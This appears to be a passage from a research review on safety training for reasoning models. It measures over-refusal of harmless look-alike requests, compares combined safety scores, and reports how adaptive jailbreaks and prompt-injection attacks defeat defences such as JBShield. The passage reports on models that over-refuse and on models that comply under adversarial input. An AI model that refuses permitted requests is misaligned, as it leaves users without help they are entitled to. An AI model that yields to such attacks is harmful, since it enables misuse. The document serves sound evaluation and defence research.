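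Official guidance covers only part of how to test such a claim. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to running and reporting these evaluations in January 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network that includes the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to use power analysis when they choose benchmarks. It does not cover agentic tests or expert-level assessments, although the network says many of the practices also apply to agents.

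The length of reasoning needs its own comparison, because accuracy can stay the same while a model writes far more or far less. Jeung and colleagues found that DirectRefusal made models much faster on reasoning tests, which they attribute to the models reasoning less, in line with their lower accuracy. Longer reasoning can matter just as much, because a model that needs 50% more tokens to reach the same answers costs about 50% more to run and will lose accuracy wherever a user limits the length of its output. Researchers could test length in the same way as accuracy, by setting a margin in advance, such as 10% more tokens, and comparing the two models' token counts on each question.

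## How many harmless requests are refused as well?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety rate on a harm test. Mathematics benchmarks may not reveal milder over-refusal, because a model can refuse anything that mentions a weapon and still solve equations. OKTest and FalseReject, like XSTest, therefore test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" as a typical pair of questions. A model that reacts to the words "blow up" will refuse both. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless questions like the second that a model refuses.

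### Over-refusal after safety training

Sun and colleagues ran all three tests on versions of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The safety rates in the last column are averages over WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT.

| Safety training | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Average refused | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
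| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 35% | 73% | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless look-alikes | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless look-alikes | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

(The paper prints R1-Act's average as 49.25%, but its three rates average 49.0%.)

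RealSafe-R1 looks slightly better than STAR-1 on safety alone, but it refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. SafeChain has the lowest over-refusal rate, mainly because the model trained on it learned to refuse so little. About 41% of that model's answers to harmful requests were still harmful.

Refusing more requests doesn't guarantee more safety. R1-Act refused more harmless requests than STAR-1 and also gave more harmful answers. Ordinary training data doesn't prevent over-refusal either. The first version of SAVeR² trained on mathematics and programming problems alongside harmful requests, and it still refused almost half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Such problems can help preserve reasoning, but they don't teach a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

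Sun and colleagues probably used only part of each test. All their rates are whole percentages, and 61% of XSTest's 250 harmless questions would be 152.5 questions. If they took 100 prompts from each test, the 2.7-point gap between SafeChain and the untrained model could be due to chance, but the larger differences could not.

### What harmless examples cost in safety

The obvious remedy is to also train on harmless prompts that look harmful. For SAVeR², Sun and colleagues added such prompts from FalseReject and rewarded reasoning that identifies the prompt as harmless, an answer consistent with that reasoning, and an answer that is correct and useful. The model still checks every prompt for harm, but it earns a high reward on these prompts only if it answers.

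On average, the share of harmless requests refused fell from 47.7% to 22.3%. The training prompts came from the same source as one of the tests, which could have inflated the improvement. This overlap can't explain most of it, though, because the rate fell by 26 percentage points on FalseReject and 32 on XSTest.

The safety rate fell from 99.0% to 96.1%, which means that harmful answers roughly quadrupled. On StrongREJECT, they rose from about 1 to 11 out of 313.

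Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy for STAR-1. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests from the dataset as harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers. After filtering, 915 examples remained. Adding all of them to the original 1,000 raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, averaged over two models. The average safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, while reasoning improved slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%.

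SAVeR² reduced over-refusal by almost 9 points for each point of safety it lost, compared with about 2.5 for STAR-1. Reinforcement learning may be better at teaching a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because it scores the model's own decisions on both. But SAVeR² started with more over-refusal, and the two teams used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

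The proportion of harmless examples matters as well. Chen and colleagues trained PreSafe on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless queries and still got low rates of harmful answers, but AltTrain lost nearly all of its safety gain when half of its 1,000 examples were harmless. The best ratio probably varies, since example length and training method also affect the result.

### From test prompts to ordinary traffic

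An over-refusal rate of 35% doesn't mean that a model turns away a third of its users. The tests consist of unusual prompts, and most people's requests look nothing like them. The rate for all harmless traffic is:

share refused = (share of look-alikes × refusal rate on look-alikes) + (share of other requests × refusal rate on other requests)

If 1% of harmless requests resemble harmful ones and the model never refuses the rest, it would refuse 0.35% of all harmless requests at STAR-1's rate of 35% and 0.65% at RealSafe-R1's rate. These figures are only illustrative, because the true share of look-alikes depends on who uses the model.

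Test prompts may be harder than average, even compared with other harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, OR-Bench is a collection of about 80,000 prompts, and its harmless set contains sensitive prompts "that models tend to over-refuse", according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* entry. Prompts chosen for that reason will give a higher refusal rate than harmless prompts that look harmful taken at random from real conversations.

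A model with a low average refusal rate can still cause serious problems for a few people. If half of a toxicologist's questions resemble harmful requests, a model with STAR-1's rate would refuse about one in six of them. A developer therefore has to measure the refusal rate on specialist questions as well as on real traffic.

### How a combined score chooses a winner

Sun and colleagues combine safety and over-refusal into one number, the harmonic mean. If S is the safety rate and A is the share of harmless requests that the model answers:

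harmonic mean = 2 × S × A ÷ (S + A)

A model that refuses everything has A = 0 and scores 0, as does a model that gives harmful answers to every harmful request. SAVeR² with harmless examples scores highest, at 85.9, and RealSafe-R1 lowest, at 51.4. But the formula weights the two rates equally, which is a judgment about how serious two very different errors are.

A different judgment can reverse a ranking. STAR-1 has S = 94.3 and A = 65, and SafeChain has S = 59.3 and A = 98. Their harmonic means are 76.9 and 73.9, so STAR-1 wins. A weighted version gives safety a weight of w:

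weighted harmonic mean = 1 ÷ [w ÷ S + (1 − w) ÷ A]

With w = 0.5 this is the ordinary harmonic mean. With w = 0.4, STAR-1 scores 74.2 and SafeChain 77.7, so SafeChain wins.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless look-alikes. With STAR-1, it would give about 6 harmful answers and refuse 315 harmless requests. With SafeChain, it would give about 41 harmful answers and refuse 18 harmless requests. Choosing STAR-1 would therefore prevent about 35 harmful answers but add 297 refusals of harmless requests, or about 8.5 for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but probably not if they would only contain swear words.

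Kim and Kim use a different combined score, F1, and treat answering as the positive outcome:

F1 = 2 × harmless answered ÷ (2 × harmless answered + harmful answered + harmless refused)

F1 gives a wrongly refused question the same weight as a harmful answer, so the score depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. A model that answers 80% of harmless prompts and 20% of harmful ones has an F1 of 0.80 on a test with 100 of each, but 0.86 on a test with 400 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones.

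F1 also gives relatively high scores to models that comply with everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that answered all of them would score 0.67. One model in Kim and Kim's experiments answered only 2% of harmful requests but scored 0.56, because it refused most of the harmless ones. Researchers should report the rates of harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused alongside any combined score, so that readers can apply their own weights.

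### Giving reasons without a refusal statement

Kim and Kim changed the responses in the training data rather than adding look-alike prompts. A typical refusal combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason, such as the danger to other people. They suspected that the stock statement teaches a model to connect refusal with alarming words, whatever the request means.

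To test this, they fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety prompts stayed the same, and only the responses varied. In each cell, the figures for harmful requests are from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the figures for harmless requests are from XSTest and OKTest.

| Response in the safety examples | Llama 8B: harmful answered | Llama 8B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered |
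|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Statement only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

Removing the statement raised the share of harmless questions answered by 19 to 32 points. Reasons that named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better still, perhaps because they specify what was wrong with the request. The models also answered a few more harmful requests. The largest rise was 8 points, for Mistral on MaliciousInstruct. On four sets of jailbreaks and other harder requests, removing the statement barely changed the average rate of harmful answers, which went from 21% to 20% for Llama and from 16% to 15% for Mistral.

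Using the same opening every time may matter more than whether that opening is a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the Llama model answered only 44% of XSTest and 46% of OKTest, almost as few as with the refusal statement. Replacing the single statement with 15 differently worded ones raised both figures to 55%. The model seems to learn the fixed opening as an easy pattern instead of learning what the request means.

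Another experiment attached the refusal statement only to training examples containing one particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The model then answered a smaller share of harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share fell from 88% to 72%. Kim and Kim say that compliance for the other words stayed comparable, but the share for "money" fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word. It fell to 36% when the statement was attached to "money" itself. Still, for each of the five words, the share was lowest when the statement was attached to that word, which supports the explanation.

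The paper also reports negligible effects on general ability. Llama's average fell by 0.8 points compared with training on both parts, but its MMLU score fell from 52.3% to 46.5%, while Mistral's rose from 46.6% to 50.9%. Changes this large in opposite directions probably reflect variation between training runs.

The main experiments included no reasoning models, and the benefit might be smaller for them because they give their reasons in the chain of thought, before any refusal statement. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal statement from the beginning of the response to the end, the Llama model answered 60% of XSTest instead of 39%, so a late statement causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. But models trained on STAR-1 reason first and still refuse many harmless questions, so order alone doesn't solve the problem.

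Phrase matching doesn't work for judging these models, because a response can refuse without saying "I cannot", for example by only explaining why counterfeiting is illegal. Kim and Kim instead used a language model as the judge and told it not to count partial refusals or overly cautious responses as real answers.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's safe completions make refusal one of three options. Yuan and colleagues first teach the model to answer harmless requests fully, to give general guidance when details would be dangerous, and to refuse with a reason and alternatives when even general help would be unsafe. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward of helpfulness multiplied by safety, which favours the most helpful response that stays within the rules.

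OpenAI also had to change its policy on crime. The test was whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may give an overview of how car thieves work but not a practical guide. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

Yuan and colleagues checked the results with people by having three to five reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, some of them harmless look-alikes, the two models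 were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

This is good evidence that the answers are more useful, but it doesn't give an over-refusal rate. A model can score higher for helpfulness just by adding safety advice to its refusals, and the gain on clearly harmless prompts was small.

Some legitimate users may get less help. GPT-5 withheld the numbers for the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, and instead referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist. This response is safer if the user's purpose is unclear, but a licensed technician would have found o3's answer more useful.

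*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the model's boundary between answering and refusing unchanged, and steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This makes mistaken refusals less frustrating, but it isn't designed to reduce their number.

### Leading models

A Stanford catalogue that holds 81 models' responses to XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' set of 450 prompts, lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. The test was still difficult for the small reasoning models in Sun and colleagues' experiment after safety training, so it remains useful for research on such models.

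OpenAI's August 2025 comparison of two of its own products, GPT-5 and o3, shows some progress on both errors. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. Among unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A combined score that counts every harmful answer equally would not show this reduction in severity. But the two products differ in much more than their safety training, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

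On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a broader comparison, the Safety Index, which covers 56 models. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones from the same areas of harm. Four of its five components are versions of public tests, including OR-Bench and FORTRESS, and the fifth tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for FORTRESS, says that experts write the adversarial prompts and that each one has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't score well by refusing indiscriminately.

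Artificial Analysis gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones because its index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That is reasonable for those harms, but if the index were a simple weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100. A user who cares mainly about helpfulness would have to look at the two rates separately.

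The index also leaves out areas where the right response depends heavily on judgment or context, such as manipulation and data privacy. Some of the hardest over-refusal cases are of this kind, because the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. A model with a high score may therefore still serve a doctor or a security researcher poorly.

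## Do the gains survive attackers who adapt?

Researchers have tested most methods for restoring refusal against fixed sets of jailbreaks, but a real attacker can change a refused request and try again. When researchers let attackers do this against related defences, the protection was usually far weaker than the original results suggested.

### Old jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses jailbreaks written before the defence existed, often to fool older models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the input to beat the particular defence and revises the input based on how the system responds.

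Suppose a defence always stops 99 of 100 known jailbreaks and always fails on the other one. A fixed test that uses each jailbreak equally often gives an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who tries them one after another always finds the one that works. A bad score on a fixed test still shows that known jailbreaks are enough to beat the defence, but a good score shows only that the defence handles the jailbreaks in the test, and the model may have trained on similar ones.

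PAIR, the automated attack used in several of the fine-tuning experiments, is partly adaptive. It adjusts to the model's replies, but nobody tuned it to the defences being tested.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and at least 71% of the time against all of them. People did even better than programs. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. (A success by any participant counted, so a single attacker would do worse.)

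Ten of the 12 defences were tested on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on adversarial examples. None of the 12 was designed for reasoning models, so the study doesn't show that STAR-1 or RECAP would fail. But most refusal training for reasoning models uses a fixed set of prompts, and Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks rarely protects against new ones.

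The team gave attackers a large computing budget because it wanted to know whether they could break a defence at all. Its reported rates therefore don't show whether breaking a defence took minutes or days.

The gap is just as wide in a leading open-weight model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under adversarial input. Their organisation, FAR.AI, notes in its DeepSeek-V4-Pro report, *Security Stress Test*, that developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model after release.

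### A defence broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a filter that checks a model's activations for signs that a prompt is harmful and that it is a jailbreak. In *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), an adaptive attack raised the attack success rate from a reported 0% in some settings to as much as 53.4%. The 53.4% excludes requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. It matches 47 successes out of 88, or 47% of the 100 requests attempted. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the weakness did not depend on one calibration setting.

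They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations line up with the model's refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. RTV compares this list with typical values for ordinary harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones. If μ is the average list for one of these groups and Σ describes how its numbers vary together, the distance from the group is:

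distance = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

With one number instead of 15, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the average. RTV flags prompts that are far from both groups. Jailbreaks tend to fall between the two, so RTV can detect them without needing examples.

RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV itself, with full knowledge of how it works, and succeeded on 7% of requests using 13 times as much computation. They tested 100 requests, so the true success rate for that attack could be as high as about 14%. Most of the extra computation went to requests on which the attack failed. The successful attacks took 181 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the attack on JBShield, so they needed less than five times as much computation.

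This is much better evidence than JBShield's original 0%, but it covers one 8-billion-parameter model, and the same people designed the defence and the attack. RTV was worse than JBShield on some older attacks, detecting 58% of PAIR prompts where JBShield detected 77%. Its threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, which would be far too many for a public service. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 81% of the adaptive prompts that had beaten JBShield.

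### How large is the gap?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fixed and adaptive attacks succeed against seven prompt injection defences. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is honest and a blanket refusal would fail them, but the method of comparison is still useful. For each defence, the paper took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap was 11.5 points on a Llama model and averaged 15.8 across the two models.

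Some of this gap may not come from adaptation. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on a subset of 40 that He and colleagues call "vulnerable", because running everything would have cost too much. Taking the highest of several rates also inflates the result, especially with so few cases. Running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would give a cleaner comparison.

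He et al. think the defences fail because they learn what known attacks look like. Their method, RETA, uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for their variety as well as their success. Against RETA, six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other, and none reached 10%. Refusal training could generate new jailbreaks in the same way, but it couldn't use the same check, because the user's task can't be trusted in a jailbreak.

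### Harder prompts and the same methods

Harder prompts can change the results even without an adaptive attacker. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) re-tested several refusal methods, including *RAPO* (2026), which trains a model to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. They used 2,500 harmful prompts from harder benchmarks, because their models did so well on the standard ones, and 2,885 harmless prompts.

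A model that refuses more of everything will give fewer harmful answers without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The last column therefore shows the percentage of harmless prompts Qwen3-8B would refuse if it reached the same rate of harmful answers by refusing extra prompts at random. The formula is 100 − 94.0 × (harmful answered ÷ 86.9), since the untrained model answered 94.0% of harmless prompts and 86.9% of harmful ones.

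| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harmless refused if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.9% | 6.0% | – |
| SAFEPATH reminder, no training | 68.2% | 13.5% | 26.2% |
| R1-Act | 57.0% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 39.1% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 55.7% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 62.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 66.6% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly reduce harmful answers by increasing over-refusal. On this model, that is true of R1-Act, which did no better than random refusal. The other defences could partly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, RAPO most of all, but the protection is far weaker than on standard tests. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model answered only 5.5% of WildJailbreak requests after STAR-1 training. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Ri and colleagues count any answer that isn't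 a refusal, even an unhelpful one.

The results also depend heavily on the starting model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 26.5% of the harmful prompts before extra training and 71.7% after training on STAR-1. As with SafeChain and Qwen3-8B, training the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 may have replaced its more cautious behavior.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Standard tests usually state the harmful aim in the prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared such prompts with ones where the model has to infer the aim from the text, using three increasingly complex kinds of inference. The table gives safety rates for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and two safety-trained versions of it, and the share of harmless XSTest questions each refused.

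| | Before | SAFEPATH | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate, aim stated | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Safety rate, simple inference | 29.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Safety rate, chained inference | 26.3% | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Safety rate, deduction | 47.5% | 85.0% | 57.0% |
| Average safety rate when inferred | 34.2% | 82.3% | 55.0% |
| Over-refusal | 1.6% | 41.2% | 36.4% |

The models trained with SAFEPATH and STAR-1 gave only safe answers when the harmful aim was stated. When it was only implied, 18% of answers were unsafe with SAFEPATH and 45% with STAR-1, compared with 66% before training. SAFEPATH may have done better because its reminder makes the model consider safety even if it hasn't recognised the request as harmful.

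These rates probably overstate how safe the models are. Fu and colleagues count an answer as unsafe only if the judge scores it 5, the maximum, so partly harmful answers count as safe. A small model may also give a safe answer because it fails to infer the aim, which could be why the original model was safest on the hardest kind of inference. And a model that refuses about 40% of XSTest's harmless questions will probably refuse some of these prompts for the wrong reasons.

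Larger models have this weakness too. Across 15 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the average safety rate for short prompts was 100% when the aim was stated and 55% when it was not. In texts of 64,000 tokens, the rates were 95% and 42%.

To check whether the models were simply failing to infer the aim, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless aims to infer in the same way. It inferred 95% to 100% of them in the longest texts, but its safety rate on the harmful versions was 40% to 53%. So the model can usually infer what a text is asking for, but often doesn't refuse when the request is harmful.

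None of these prompts changed in response to the model, so this was not an adaptive attack. An attacker who revised them after each refusal would presumably succeed more often.

### Thinking time as a defence

If a model needs reasoning to recognise a harmful aim, giving it more time to reason might help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without extra training. On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic with an instruction to ignore part of the prompt, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

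Results for harmful requests depended on the test. Against 35 fixed jailbreaks, longer reasoning made the models steadily safer. Against an automated attacker that learned from up to 25 attempts, the researchers found little evidence that it helped. They blame the judge, which counted as harmful some answers that OpenAI's policies arguably allowed. That may be right, but anyone who had seen only the fixed test would have expected a clear improvement.

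Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning time, and the researchers then tested each level with the prompts collected at the others.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
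| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning doubled the number of attempts needed for a success. If every attempt at a given reasoning length has the same probability of working, the difference between the shortest and longest is about two standard errors, so some of it could be due to chance. Even against the longest reasoning, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

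In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using 12 open models, including some trained on STAR-1. They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens by forcing the models to stop early or continue. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection but made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every length.

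When Wu and colleagues scored the chain of thought instead of the answer, longer reasoning made the models 20% to 40% less safe on harmful requests. They argue that each extra token is another chance to write something harmful, so the risk accumulates. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 for every token, harmful material would appear in about 10% of chains of thought with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Assuming a constant chance is too strong once the reasoning has reached a refusal, since the rest may carry almost no risk. But the measured decline in safety doesn't depend on this assumption, and it matters for any model whose reasoning users can read.

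Ri and colleagues offer a reason why extra time does so little: the outcome is largely settled before the reasoning begins. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought in four open models. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the probe gave the refusal a higher score 84% to 95% of the time. They also cut each chain of thought after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from that point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measure disagreement as:

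disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model, which corresponds to roughly 95% agreement. Peng and colleagues' experiments with borrowed openings suggest that the first fifth of the reasoning could still matter.

Switching reasoning off shows the effect of the whole chain of thought. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with and without reasoning, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning made three models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

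Fu and colleagues' results look very different. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safety rate on inferred aims from 72% to 92% in short prompts and from 12% to 63% in the longest ones. (The paper's overall average for low effort, 27.0%, is slightly too low to fit these figures.) The smaller GPT-OSS-20B didn't recognise the inferred aim as harmful in 72.7% of its failures at low effort, compared with 13.0% at high effort.

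The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the model has to infer the harmful aim, because more reasoning then gives it a better chance to detect the harm. When the request states the aim openly, the model can recognise the harm before it starts reasoning. Yong and Bach found that models usually do recognise it and then reason their way into answering.

Training may be just as important as reasoning effort. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in GPT-OSS models, and *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more effort protected GPT models against one attack but gave inconsistent or worse protection in several other models. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consult safety policies, so extra reasoning may help only models that have learned to use it for safety. *RAPO* is consistent with this view. Its tests on Qwen3-1.7B linked robustness to the length of the safety reasoning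 specifically, though a link in one small model doesn't establish causation.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation protected models against strong attacks only if earlier training had already made them fairly robust. Most of their evidence comes from altered images. If the same is true of text, longer thinking can strengthen refusal training but can't replace it.

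### What a robustness test should report

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, most importantly the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's parameters and internal states, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who can see only its text. Anyone can download the distilled DeepSeek models, so a test of their refusal should assume that the attacker has full access and knows the defence.

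The attacker's budget matters because almost any defence may fail eventually. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore ranks models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them. In July 2026, it compared four leading models under identical conditions and found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This measure can distinguish between two models even if an attacker with an unlimited budget would succeed against both 100% of the time.

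Test results should also include the number of attempts the attacker made per request, since a small chance of failure adds up over repeated tries. The harmful requests and the attack styles should both be absent from the training data. This is hard to ensure because many methods train on WildJailbreak and then test on prompts from the same collection. The same version of the model, with the same settings, should also be tested for over-refusal, because developers could otherwise improve robustness by making the model refuse more of everything.

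Finally, readers need to know who ran the attack. Nasr and colleagues encourage developers to attack their own defences, which they know best, but developers have little incentive to keep going once the results look good. An attack by an outside team with the same information and a reward for success is more convincing. Anthropic's tests of its filters came close to this. The company paid outsiders to attack the filters and published the hours and query counts, but it ran the programme itself.

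None of the refusal methods for reasoning models described so far has a published result as complete as this example, whose figures are invented: "An outside team with the model's weights and a description of the defence spent up to $200 on each of 300 requests that were not in the training data. It got harmful answers to 12% of them within 10 attempts and 41% within 100. The same model refused 6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones."
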